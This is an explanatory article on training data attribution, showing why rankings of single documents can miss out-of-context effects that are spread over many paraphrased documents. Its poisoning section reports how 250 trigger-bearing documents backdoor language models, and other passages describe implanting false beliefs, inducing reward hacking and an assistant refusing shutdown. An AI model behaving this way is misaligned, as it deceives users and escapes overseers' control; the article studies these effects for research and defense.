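# Influence spread over many training documents, and why rankings of single documents can miss it

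## Out-of-context effects and the attempt to trace them to documents

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Its training set may hold billions of documents, and each one slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model keeps only the parameters after training, but the documents still affect its behavior through them. An *out-of-context effect* is a change in a model's behavior that comes from training documents whose content is not in the prompt. *Training data attribution* starts from something the model wrote and estimates how much given training documents contributed to it. Most attribution methods score documents one at a time and show the highest scorers to a human reader. This suits an output that comes from a handful of documents, but it is much less clear that it suits one to which several hundred documents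 each contributed very little.

### A chatbot that answers in German

The best-known demonstration of an out-of-context effect comes from *Taken out of context* (2023), in which Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented seven chatbots and wrote descriptions of them. One chatbot, Pangolin, is made by a fictitious company called Latent AI and answers in German. The experimenters fine-tuned existing language models on the descriptions, meaning they trained the models further on this text, and checked that no description contained an example of the behavior it described. Then they asked the model, in English, how Pangolin would respond to an ordinary question, such as one about the weather. A model that has learned from the description replies in German, although the prompt never mentions German.

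In a harder version, the prompt leaves out the name Pangolin too and refers only to Latent AI's assistant. The model must then combine information from two training documents, one connecting the company with Pangolin and one connecting Pangolin with German. In both versions, the experimenters used hundreds of paraphrases of each description, since repeating a single sentence many times had not been enough.

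Berglund and colleagues call the underlying ability *out-of-context reasoning*: recalling facts from training and using them at test time, when the prompt does not directly point to them. In in-context learning, by contrast, the prompt itself would contain the instruction to answer in German. More formally, they count a model as reasoning out of context if a training document influences its output on a prompt that has no obvious connection to the document. A footnote adds that the model must be one that would not have given this answer without training on the document "or a document with the same information". The last clause matters for attribution because removing one of 300 paraphrases from the training set leaves 299 documents with the same information. The condition therefore concerns the fact and not any particular document that states it.

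### Stated facts and implied facts

Pangolin is a case of what *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) calls *deductive* out-of-context reasoning, in which the model uses a proposition stated in its training data. The paper notes that for this form, the query must contain a keyword that also occurs in the relevant training statement, or in the first statement of a chain. In the harder Pangolin test, that keyword is the company's name, which leads to the document about who made Pangolin. The document about German shares no keyword with the prompt, so a plain text search would not find it. This is one reason to want a method that examines the model as well as the text.

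In the *inductive* form, no document states the fact. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and a place identified only as "City 50337", which was Paris. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that a nearby city would not reveal the answer. One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a large circle around the known one, and several such circles together determine its location. After about 5,000 such data points per unknown city, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average, and they could also answer questions about its country and food.

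In another of their tasks, the model saw the results of individual coin flips and had to tell whether a coin came up heads with probability 0.7 or 0.8. Making that distinction with 90 percent confidence requires at least 122 flips, so a single flip provides very little evidence. Effects of this kind also extend well beyond quizzes about hidden quantities. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites work in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it act in general as if it belonged to that century.

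The two forms differ in how easily a reader looking for an explanation can recognize the relevant documents. A Pangolin description states the fact outright, so the reader will recognize it if it turns up. A line giving the distance from City 50337 to Sydney explains nothing by itself, and the reader could pass over it even at the top of a list. In both forms, the behavior depends on a set of documents, and removing any one of them would probably change little.

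### What attribution tries to measure

Tracing an output to training documents requires specifying the output precisely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, defines a *query* as a prompt together with a completion. One of its queries is a request that an AI assistant consent to being shut down, followed by the assistant's refusal. For Pangolin, the query would be the English question plus one particular German reply.

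The *measurement* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the completion after the prompt:

$$f(\theta) = \log p(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt};\, \theta)$$

θ stands for all the model's parameters. The measurement is in nats. An increase of one nat multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72, and an increase of 0.01 nats raises it by about one percent. Logarithms are convenient because a model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reply's probability is the product of the token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. If fine-tuning lifts a German reply from a probability of one in a million to one in ten, the measurement rises by about 11.5 nats.

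The contribution of some documents to the query then has a natural definition. Remove them, train the model again without them, and see how far the measurement moves. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write this for any set S of documents in a training set D as

$$\Delta(S) = f(\theta_{D \setminus S}) - f(\theta_D)$$

where the subscript gives the data that the model trained on. If S holds a single document, Δ is that document's *leave-one-out effect*. If S holds more, it is the *group effect*. With log-probability as the measurement, removing documents that supported the reply makes Δ negative, and people usually speak of the size of the drop.

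Measuring leave-one-out effects directly is possible only on a very small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a check for 50 training examples, using GPT2-small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards, and a training set of 1,024 short sequences. The check took 2,550 training runs, because each of 50 random seeds required one run on the full data and one run without each of the 50 examples. Multiple seeds are needed because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs on identical documents produce somewhat different models. That difference can easily be larger than the effect of any single document. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this sensitivity to chance among the standing objections to using the leave-one-out effect as a target, along with its tendency to miss effects that exist only at the level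 of groups.

Measuring a group effect takes less computation, because one comparison covers the whole group. Berglund and colleagues made such a comparison by training a second model on the same data minus every description of Pangolin. Only the model trained with the descriptions learned to collect a hidden reward for answering in German. But they knew which documents to remove because they had written the descriptions themselves. An investigator with an unfamiliar training set does not know which documents to remove and cannot try every subset, because even 300 documents have around 10⁹⁰ subsets.

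### The influence function

An *influence function* replaces retraining with a calculation on the finished model. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it into deep learning in 2017. Suppose that document z receives a little extra weight ε in the training objective, and that the parameters settle into a new optimum. How fast does the measurement change as ε grows from zero? The answer is

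$$I(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta^\star)$$

where θ* denotes the trained parameters and L(z, θ) is the loss on document z, a number that is high when the model predicts the document badly.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor, the document gradient, is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on z rises fastest. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters to lower the loss. The middle factor is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix that describes how sharply the average loss over the whole training set curves in each direction. Extra weight on z hardly moves the parameters in directions where the curvature is strong, because the rest of the data constrain them, but it moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying by H⁻¹ accounts for this difference and gives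 the predicted shift of the parameters. The first factor, the query gradient, describes how the measurement responds to a small move in each direction. Multiplying it by the shift gives a single number.

At the optimum, the gradient of the training objective is zero. Extra weight on z adds ε∇L(z) to this gradient, and the parameters move by δ until the curvature of the objective balances it, so Hδ + ε∇L(z) = 0. Solving for δ gives −εH⁻¹∇L(z), and multiplying by the query gradient gives the change in f. For example, in a model with a single parameter, if the query gradient is 2, the document gradient is −0.5 and the curvature is 4, then I(z) = −2 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.25. With a curvature of 40, I(z) would be 0.025.

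In a training set of N documents, each document has weight 1/N, so adding a second copy of z changes the measurement by about I(z)/N, and removing z changes it by about −I(z)/N. The factor 1/N is the same for every document, so it does not affect their order. Grosse and colleagues interpret their values as the effect of adding one copy, so an influence of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the log-probability of the completion by one nat. The number that an attribution method gives to one document for one query is the document's *influence score*.

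The method is attractive because it requires no retraining and computes the product of the query gradient and the inverse Hessian only once per query. Each document then requires one gradient and one multiplication. However, the method relies on assumptions that language models do not generally satisfy, mainly that training reached a well-defined minimum and that the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in training is a good guide to the effect of removing it.

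An investigator sorts the documents by influence score and reads the few with the highest scores, the *top-ranked list*. For the shutdown query on the largest model, the first entry that Grosse and colleagues show is a science-fiction passage in which Hal, a ship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. Scores depend on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares twelve methods and finds that those built on different principles agree only partly about which data matter.

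### Three ways to miss a group

Suppose a training set of ten million documents contains 300 paraphrases of the Pangolin description, and removing all 300 would lower the log-probability of a German reply by 6 nats. (The figures here and below are invented.) An investigator who uses scores for single documents could miss the paraphrases for three reasons.

One possible reason that rankings of single documents miss the paraphrases is that each of the 300 has only a tiny effect, because the others duplicate it. If one is removed and the model is retrained, the model still learns the same fact from the remaining 299. The leave-one-out effect may be a thousandth of a nat, and a perfect estimator would give that same value. Improving the influence function doesn't help, because it would still measure the effect of one document at a time.

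Even if every paraphrase has a reasonably large effect, say 0.02 nats, and the method estimates it correctly, the paraphrases can still be lost among unrelated documents. If just one in a thousand of the other documents scores above 0.02, whether through a shared turn of phrase or an error in the approximation, then some 10,000 documents rank above the first paraphrase, too many for anyone to read through. Grosse and colleagues raise the possibility that part of the influence distribution resembles a random walk, with different sequences raising and lowering the probability in ways that mostly cancel. They also mark some high-scoring sequences as spurious, because nearly all of the score came from a few tokens and the text often looked irrelevant to the query, and they leave open whether these scores reflect algorithmic error or genuine influence. The scores still contain the evidence about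 the group, since someone who knew which 300 to add up would get the right total.

The remaining failure comes from adding up scores. The *additive group score*, the sum of the members' influence scores, can misstate the group effect even when the investigator has the right group. Heo and colleagues point out that additivity follows from the first-order approximation and is not a property of retraining. The sum can be too high or too low. Adding two near-duplicates to a training set has about the same effect as adding one, so the sum is too high. When similar documents are removed together, the sum tends to be too low, because each score is for removing one document while all the other copies stay. In the duplicated case above, 300 leave-one-out effects of a thousandth of a nat add up to 0.3 nats, while retraining without the whole group would show a drop of 6 nats.

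## How many documents an out-of-context effect takes

The idea that out-of-context effects need hundreds of documents comes from the Pangolin experiments. Berglund and colleagues began with a single sentence for each of their seven chatbots. They fine-tuned GPT-3-175B on 300 copies of each sentence for up to five epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), then tested it with 100 questions per chatbot. The model responded as the chatbot should at most 6 percent of the time. It had scored 2 percent before fine-tuning, and the experimenters attribute the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. Training for one epoch gave a better score than training for five.

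Paraphrases did raise accuracy, to 17 percent. The experimenters wrote five versions of each description by hand and had ChatGPT vary them until there were 300 per chatbot, some as loose as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin".

To test whether variety or quantity mattered, the experimenters kept the size of the training set fixed and changed only the share of paraphrases among the repeats. With repeats alone, accuracy was about zero. With 10 percent paraphrases, it was significantly above the untrained model's 2 percent. If the share was the same for every chatbot, 10 percent means about 30 wordings of each description, so the effect begins with dozens of paraphrases, not the 300 that the experimenters chose to use.

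The training sets in this test also contained *demonstrations*, short dialogues in which three other chatbots carry out their own tasks, such as answering in French. Combining demonstrations with repeated sentences had no effect. But adding 50 demonstrations for each of the three chatbots to 300 paraphrases raised the score from 17 to 37 percent. None of these 150 dialogues involves a chatbot from the test, so an out-of-context effect can also depend on documents that don't state the fact.

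The 37 percent is an average over very uneven results. GPT-3-175B always produced the stock phrase that one chatbot repeats, gave the right international calling code 60 percent of the time, and scored zero on answering in German. The wording of the test question also mattered. In the harder version, which names only the company, the best model averaged 9 percent over all tasks, but with one prompt GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. The number of documents an effect takes therefore depends partly on which behavior one tests and how.

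### Removing all 300 Pangolin descriptions

Berglund and colleagues ran their removal experiment on LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model from Meta. The full training set had 3,100 documents: 300 descriptions of each of ten chatbots, and 50 demonstrations for each of two of them. The control set lacked the 300 descriptions of Pangolin, just under 10 percent of the data. Both models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces replies and those with higher numerical rewards become more likely. The prompts asked in English for Pangolin's one-sentence review of a film. A reply earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 points for being in German.

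The model trained on the descriptions ended with an average reward of 9.16, and after 500 training steps it replied in German 88 percent of the time. The control model never learned to earn the German bonus and ended with an average reward of 0.95. Each figure averages 50 runs, so chance does not plausibly explain the difference.

The measured group effect is about 8.2 points, but reinforcement learning may have greatly amplified it. The training documents also described another chatbot, Narwhal, as Spanish-speaking, again without demonstrations, and at the start of reinforcement learning the model replied in Spanish as Narwhal only 0.01 percent of the time. If German was about as rare for Pangolin, the descriptions had raised its probability only slightly, and the large bonus produced the rest of the increase. Such a small rise in probability can still be a large change in log-probability.

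Berglund and colleagues tested only two cases, no descriptions and all 300. Their results therefore don't support dividing the 8.2 points evenly among the descriptions, which would give each one 0.027 points.

### Tens of thousands of synthetic documents

Later experiments used far more text. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, a language model writes documents such as news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat an invented fact as true, and another model is trained on them as if they were ordinary web pages. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts this way, usually with 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives the same standard number. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*,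 used 10,000 documents to teach a model one fact. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report good results with about 9,600 longer documents, totaling about 20.5 million tokens.

These numbers don't mean that a fact takes 10,000 documents to learn, because synthetic documents are cheap (Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for 40,000) and there is little reason to look for the minimum. The task is also harder than Pangolin, because the model has already been trained on a good deal of text that contradicts the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and on nothing about a fictitious chatbot. Slocum and colleagues could predict fairly well how firmly a false fact would take hold from the probability the model assigned it before fine-tuning.

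Some of the largest amounts of text were used to change a model's general tendency. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote documents about reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. One set of 149.9 million tokens describes Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another of 92.3 million tokens describes it as never doing so. Neither set contains a demonstration of reward hacking. After three epochs on the first set, the largest model in the series hacked rewards in 9.1 percent of test cases instead of 4.7 percent. After the second set, it did so in 3.5 percent. The authors call the large volume of text a key limitation and suggest trying smaller or more realistic sets in future work.

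### What the documents say matters as well as how many there are

Several experiments show that the effect of a given number of documents depends on which documents they are. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents asserting a false fact and varied how many different prompts a language model was given to write them. At the low end, all 40,000 were paraphrases of one background description. On direct questions about the false fact, the paraphrases worked about as well as the diverse documents. They worked much worse on questions that depended on the fact only indirectly, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget after training on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F.

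Slocum and colleagues also started with poor documents, some vague or inconsistent with the background story and some with placeholders such as "[Name Here]" left in, and had a language model revise them. Making the documents consistent, or having them assert the false fact more directly, substantially strengthened the trained model's belief in it. Making them look more realistic did much less, and replacing fictional people and institutions with famous ones had no strong effect. A document that clearly supports the fact seems to contribute more than one that mentions it in passing, although the experiment compared whole sets of documents, not individual ones.

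Højmark and Scheurer often found that a model could recall an implanted fact when asked but still failed to act on it. Documents closer to the test situation sometimes helped a lot. For a programming test, they suggest replacing the general statement that European regulators prefer defensive programming with documents about what compliance requires when refactoring TypeScript code. Thousands of texts from the same generator can also be much less varied than their number suggests. At one point, Højmark and Scheurer's synthetic data contained the name Sarah Chen 439,000 times.

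*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case in which the content of training examples matters more than their number. Its training set of 3,600 examples describes fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always comes before the description, and the test gives the description and asks for the name. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored near zero. When a language model wrote additional training examples, including rephrasings and reversed statements, accuracy became very high. More sentences in the original order would presumably have helped little, because the model had learned to prefer the wrong names, the ones it had seen as completions.

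Variety also seems to determine how long adding more text keeps helping. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) reports diminishing returns from adding more rewritten documents, which its authors suspect result from limited diversity. When they had each rewrite answer a specific question, accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. These tests measure knowledge, but Højmark and Scheurer found that a model can know something without acting on it.

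### Facts that no document states

In the inductive form, statistics sometimes sets a minimum number of documents. Telling a 0.7 coin from a 0.8 coin takes at least 122 flips, whatever the training method. The models in *Connecting the Dots* did pick up the difference. By comparing the probabilities that the trained models gave to a bias of 0.8, the experimenters could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. The flips are also nearly interchangeable, since one "heads" is as informative as another. Many documents each contribute a little here because of how the task is designed.

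That conclusion doesn't apply to the cities. Although the experimenters added noise to the distances, the model probably didn't need all 5,045 examples per city, since a few exact ones would be enough. The same goes for a task in which models inferred arithmetic functions from inputs and outputs, where about 5,000 of the 96,000 examples were relevant to any one question. The experimenters say they did not try to minimize the number of examples, and they leave finding the necessary number to future work.

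Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, suggest what such examples might have in common. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and ran another task in which the model learns to prefer risky or safe options. They trained only a small add-on to one layer and recorded what it added to the model's internal activations at 40 token positions, half of them in a text about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of these additions lay along a single line. Replacing the add-on with one fixed vector, called a *steering vector*, often produced the same out-of-context effect.

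A simple internal change doesn't imply that many documents are necessary. If fine-tuning amounts to finding one direction, thousands of examples could each move the model slightly in that direction. But the experiment did not measure what single examples contribute, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which one example was enough to learn a steering vector.

### 250 poisoned documents

The main evidence that a few documents can have a large effect comes from research on deliberate attacks. An attacker *poisons* a training set by adding documents to it so that the model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase, the trigger, appears in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on 72 models they trained from scratch.

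Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on correspondingly more clean text. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. Berglund and colleagues had seen something similar on a small scale. When they mixed web text into the chatbot data until the web text made up 80 percent of the total, accuracy fell only modestly.

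Souly and colleagues also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when it saw the trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger.

The poisoning result, 250 documents out of many millions, is compatible with the idea that out-of-context effects take a lot of text. The number is close to the 300 paraphrases per chatbot, and still far too many for any single document to be the cause. The poisoned documents also make the behavior easier to learn. They contain the trigger and demonstrate the behavior, so the model only has to continue a pattern from its training data, while the Pangolin descriptions contain no German replies. The removal experiment suggests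 how much demonstrations help. One chatbot, Barracuda, had 50 demonstrations of French in addition to its descriptions, and before reinforcement learning the model already replied in French as Barracuda 6.1 percent of the time. As Narwhal, which had only descriptions, it replied in Spanish 0.01 percent of the time. The poisoning result therefore shows that a few hundred documents can be enough in a huge training set, but not that a few hundred descriptions would be.

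### How the effect grows with the number of documents

An effect that appears only with hundreds of paraphrases may still come from a few of them, so the number needed does not show that each contributes little or that all contribute equally. If one wording in a hundred is effective and the others do nothing, a set of 300 will contain at least one effective wording about 95 percent of the time, while a set of 10 usually will not. An experimenter would conclude that the effect takes hundreds of paraphrases, but a ranking of single documents might well find the few that caused the effect.

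To tell these cases apart, one needs at least a curve of the effect against the number of documents, and preferably several different sets of each size. If a few lucky wordings do the work, small sets will succeed or fail at random. If every paraphrase adds a little, sets of the same size will give similar results. Berglund and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with three random seeds but kept the training set the same, so their repetitions can't settle the question. The curves that exist are these:

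| Experiment | What the experimenters varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, chatbots | Share of paraphrases in a training set of fixed size | About 0% accuracy with no paraphrases; significantly above the 2% baseline at a 10% share |
| Slocum and colleagues, false facts | 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents | Belief typically appears between 2,000 and 10,000; for implausible facts it keeps growing up to 40,000 |
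| Hu and colleagues, pro-hacking documents | Amount of training, from checkpoints of one run | Change visible after 16 steps (about 14 million tokens), peak after 64 steps (about 59 million) |
| *Synthetic Mixed Training*, knowledge questions | Number of synthetic tokens | Diminishing returns; with more diverse rewrites, a steady gain for each doubling |
| Sutradhar and Roger, facts in the prompt | Number of different facts in training | Belief rate of 0.09 with none, 0.65 with 100, 0.86 with 10,000 |
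| Souly and colleagues, gibberish attack | 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents | Failure at 100, success at 250 and 500 |
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | Poisoned samples seen so far, at different shares of the data | Success rises with the number seen, with nearly the same curve for every share |

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a tag stating its fact, and then tested whether the model would treat a new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. Because the tag supplies the new fact in context, their curve does not measure an out-of-context effect. It plots belief rate against the number of training facts, with 200 to 500 documents for each, so it does not show how many documents one fact takes. It is still the best-measured example of diminishing returns. The first 100 facts raised the belief rate by 0.56 and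 the next 9,900 raised it by 0.21, so an average fact among the first 100 contributed about 260 times as much as an average later one.

At the lower end, several curves look like a threshold, with little visible effect up to some number of documents and then a rapid rise. This may come partly from how experimenters score the replies. A judge who marks replies as German or not German will report zero while the probability of a German reply climbs from one in a million to one in a thousand, a rise of 6.9 nats in log-probability. The first documents may therefore have raised the log-probability a lot without changing any graded answer. Souly and colleagues did use a continuous measure for the gibberish attack, but they also set a cutoff above which they counted an attack as successful.

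Most of the curves also don't separate the effect of more documents from the effect of more training steps, because a larger set usually means more steps. Slocum and colleagues separated them by holding the number of steps fixed and training on fewer documents for more epochs. For plausible facts, they could use substantially fewer documents without weakening the belief. For an implausible claim about a programming comment, the model expressed the belief in 80 percent of open-ended answers with 40,000 documents and 50 percent with 2,000. Højmark and Scheurer kept the number of training tokens fixed, and in several of their experiments three epochs over fewer documents worked better than one epoch over more. Some of the rise between 2,000 and 10,000 documents therefore probably comes from additional training, and repeating the smaller set would have produced it too. Repeats had no effect in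 the experiments of Berglund and colleagues, but they repeated a single sentence, and 2,000 different documents already contain a lot of variety.

Beyond a certain point, adding documents often has little further effect. The reward-hacking effect peaked after about 59 million tokens, less than halfway through the first pass over the 149.9 million tokens, and two more epochs did not increase it. Hu and colleagues are unsure why but suspect the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The flattening in the false-fact experiments is easier to interpret, because 10,000 documents were enough for Llama to give the false answer to most direct questions about the more plausible facts. An investigator who deleted a random 30,000 of the 40,000 documents and retrained the model would still find the false belief, even though the deleted documents would have been more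 than enough to create it.

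## Why a document's effect shrinks when others say the same thing

If 30,000 of 40,000 documents about a false fact are removed from a training set, a model still learns the fact from the rest. Likewise, it still learns about Pangolin if one of 300 descriptions is removed. This is called *substitution*. Documents with the same content can replace one another, so the effect of each one depends on how many of the others are present.

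Let F(k) be the effect on the query when the training set contains k paraphrases of a fact and everything else stays the same, with F(0) = 0. For simplicity, suppose all paraphrases work equally well. With 300 of them, the group effect is F(300), and the leave-one-out effect of any one paraphrase is F(300) − F(299). If F has nearly leveled off by 300, the group effect can be large while every leave-one-out effect is tiny.

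If the 300 paraphrases were removed one at a time, with the model retrained after each removal, the drops would add up to exactly F(300). On a curve that flattens, most of that total would come from the later removals, when few paraphrases were left. An additive group score simply multiplies the first drop by 300.

### A worked example with two curves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the effect, as a share of the most that the fact could ever contribute, is

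$$F(k) = 1 - e^{-k/30}$$

Each new paraphrase of the fact closes about 3.3 percent of the remaining gap between the combined effect and its maximum of 1. With 300 paraphrases present, removing them all lowers the effect by almost 1. Removing just one lowers it by about 0.0000015, and 300 times that is about 0.0005, roughly 2,000 times too small. Adding one paraphrase to a training set that has none raises the effect by 0.033, and 300 times that is 9.8, nearly ten times the maximum. Both single-paraphrase effects are exact, so only the starting point explains why the first estimate is far too low and the second far too high.

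Some effects may begin more slowly, with the first few documents doing almost nothing. An S-shaped curve describes this case:

$$F(k) = \frac{k^4}{k^4 + 100^4}$$

It reaches one half at 100 paraphrases and is steepest at about 88. The table compares the two curves and includes a middle case in which each of the other 299 paraphrases is present with probability one half, as happens when experimenters train on random halves of a data set.

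| | First curve | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all 300 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Removing one of 300 | 0.0000015 | 0.00016 |
| The same, times 300 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| Adding one to a random half of the others | 0.00023 | 0.0038 |
| The same, times 300 | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| Adding one to none | 0.033 | 0.00000001 |
| The same, times 300 | 9.8 | 0.000003 |

On the S-shaped curve, the first paraphrase has almost no effect because the model needs many more, and the last has little effect because the model already has enough. Between the two ends, the sum of the paraphrases' individual effects can also be too high. If the training set contained 88 paraphrases, removing one would have an effect of about 0.011. The sum over all 88 would be 0.94, but removing them together would have an effect of only 0.37. With 132 paraphrases, the sum happens to be right. An additive group score can therefore be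 too high or too low, and methods that correct it for overlap between documents have to allow for both.

An effect of 0.0000015 is nearly impossible to measure by retraining. If chance typically moves the result by 0.01 from one run to the next, reducing the error to even the size of the effect would take more than 80 million runs with the document and as many without it.

The shape of the curve also matters when an investigator finds most of the group but not all of it. Suppose she removes 270 of the 300 paraphrases and retrains. On the first curve, the remaining 30 still produce 63 percent of the full effect, so the effect drops by only 0.37 and she might conclude that she had found a minor cause. On the S-shaped curve, the same removal reduces the effect by 0.98.

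### Near-duplicates in 1,000 fine-tuned models

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured substitution directly by fine-tuning GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open language model, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Of these records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 original records and four near-duplicates of each, made by replacing one token of the answer with a random token.

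The experimenters measured the influence of one record on another as the average loss on the second record over all models trained without the first, minus the average over all models trained with it. Researchers often use a record's influence on itself, called *self-influence*, to measure how far a model has memorized a text. Self-influence averaged 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with near-duplicates.

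Judged by self-influence, the models had memorized records with near-duplicates less well than unique records. But when given only the question, a model reproduced the answers to records with near-duplicates much better. Their average BLEU score, which measures text overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. When asked where the name Chilean sea bass comes from, a model repeated most of the training answer word for word, although it said the fish wholesaler who invented the name was John L. L. Smith instead of Lee Lantz.

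The value of 0.495 is probably higher than the true leave-one-out effect. A random half of the data contains, on average, only two of a record's four near-duplicates, and in one model out of 16 it contains none, so the record is sometimes the only source of the answer. With 300 paraphrases, random halves are much less help in revealing a single document's effect, because about 150 of the others remain.

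### Whether a ranking still finds the group

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a lower rank. For one record with near-duplicates, Meeus and colleagues show the influence of all 1,500 records, and the five largest values belong to the record itself and its four near-duplicates. Substitution had reduced all five scores, but they were still higher than those of unrelated records, so an investigator who read the top five would have found the entire group.

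A record's influence scores also hinted at whether it had near-duplicates. The largest influence was on average 9.1 times the second largest for unique records, but only 1.3 times for records with near-duplicates. The experimenters then used 1,000 image classifiers to look for low ratios among 20,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. They considered only photographs with above-median self-influence. The one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The two were nearly identical, and the next five cases were also near-duplicates.

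These results suggest that redundancy alone doesn't make a ranking fail. But the groups had at most five members, and self-influence fell by a factor of about three. On the first curve of the worked example, a paraphrase's score falls by a factor of about 20,000 when it is one of 300 rather than the only one, which could easily put it below unrelated documents. Also, swapping one token leaves a text almost unchanged, while paraphrases of a description may share few words.

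Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, studied a case closer to paraphrases. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. In one task, each fact stated the value that a made-up function always returns, and the documents included tutorials, reference pages and cheat sheets. They then asked the model for the value in a form that appeared in none of the documents. When N documents stated the fact, they measured recall as the share of those documents that ranked in the top N.

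Two gradient-based attribution methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, got worse at finding the documents for a fact as the number of those documents grew. In a test with 50 facts, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact, not far above the 0.02 that a random order would give. The recall of EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues used for their influence functions, fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

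Substitution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yu and colleagues recovered most of the lost recall without retraining the models. They changed the loss used to compute the gradients, since the usual gradients nearly vanish on tokens the model already predicts with confidence, and they averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. One test had 50 documents per fact and misleading documents that imitated the query's wording. There, the two changes raised the recall of a very simple method, the dot product of the query and document gradients, from 0.01 to 1.00. The gradients had contained enough information to identify all the relevant documents, but tokens unrelated to the fact had obscured it.

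The simple method does not correct for curvature and is not designed to predict what happens after a removal. Fifty documents that teach the same fact can therefore all receive high scores, even if deleting any one of them would change nothing. This helps someone looking for the whole group, but finding the right documents does not show that the method estimates their leave-one-out effects correctly. A plain keyword search also did well in this test, because each function had its own name. The harder Pangolin prompt has no such keyword to identify the document about German.

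The same experiments offer some support for the S-shaped curve. In another task, the model had to learn invented rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as sending a suitcase to one queue if it was torn. Models trained on one document per rule performed near chance, and the experimenters left them out of the main comparison. This result fits the curve's prediction that a first document has almost no effect, although accuracy can stay near chance while the probability of the right answer is already rising.

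### Telling a document from its near-duplicates

Substitution also complicates *membership inference*, which tries to tell from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training set. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of a text from that of its *family* of near-duplicates. They compare training sets that contain neither the text nor its family, only the text, only the family, or both. Comparing the last two gives the effect of the text when its family is already there, which corresponds to F(k + 1) − F(k).

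In one experiment, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, another open language model, on news articles, including 200 that other outlets had republished with changes. They set a standard membership test so that it wrongly flagged about 1 percent of articles as training data when neither the article nor its near-duplicates were in the training set. When the near-duplicates were in the training set but the article was not, the test flagged the article 99.7 percent of the time. The near-duplicates had changed the model's response to the article about as much as the article would have.

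An experiment with image classifiers comes closest to the worked example. The experimenters varied the number of near-duplicates of a picture from 1 to 16 and measured how well a test could detect the picture and, separately, its family, on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). As the family grew, detection of the picture with its family present fell from 0.09 to 0.01, while detection of the family rose from 0.12 to 0.48. One more picture came to have almost no effect, even though the effect of the group kept growing.

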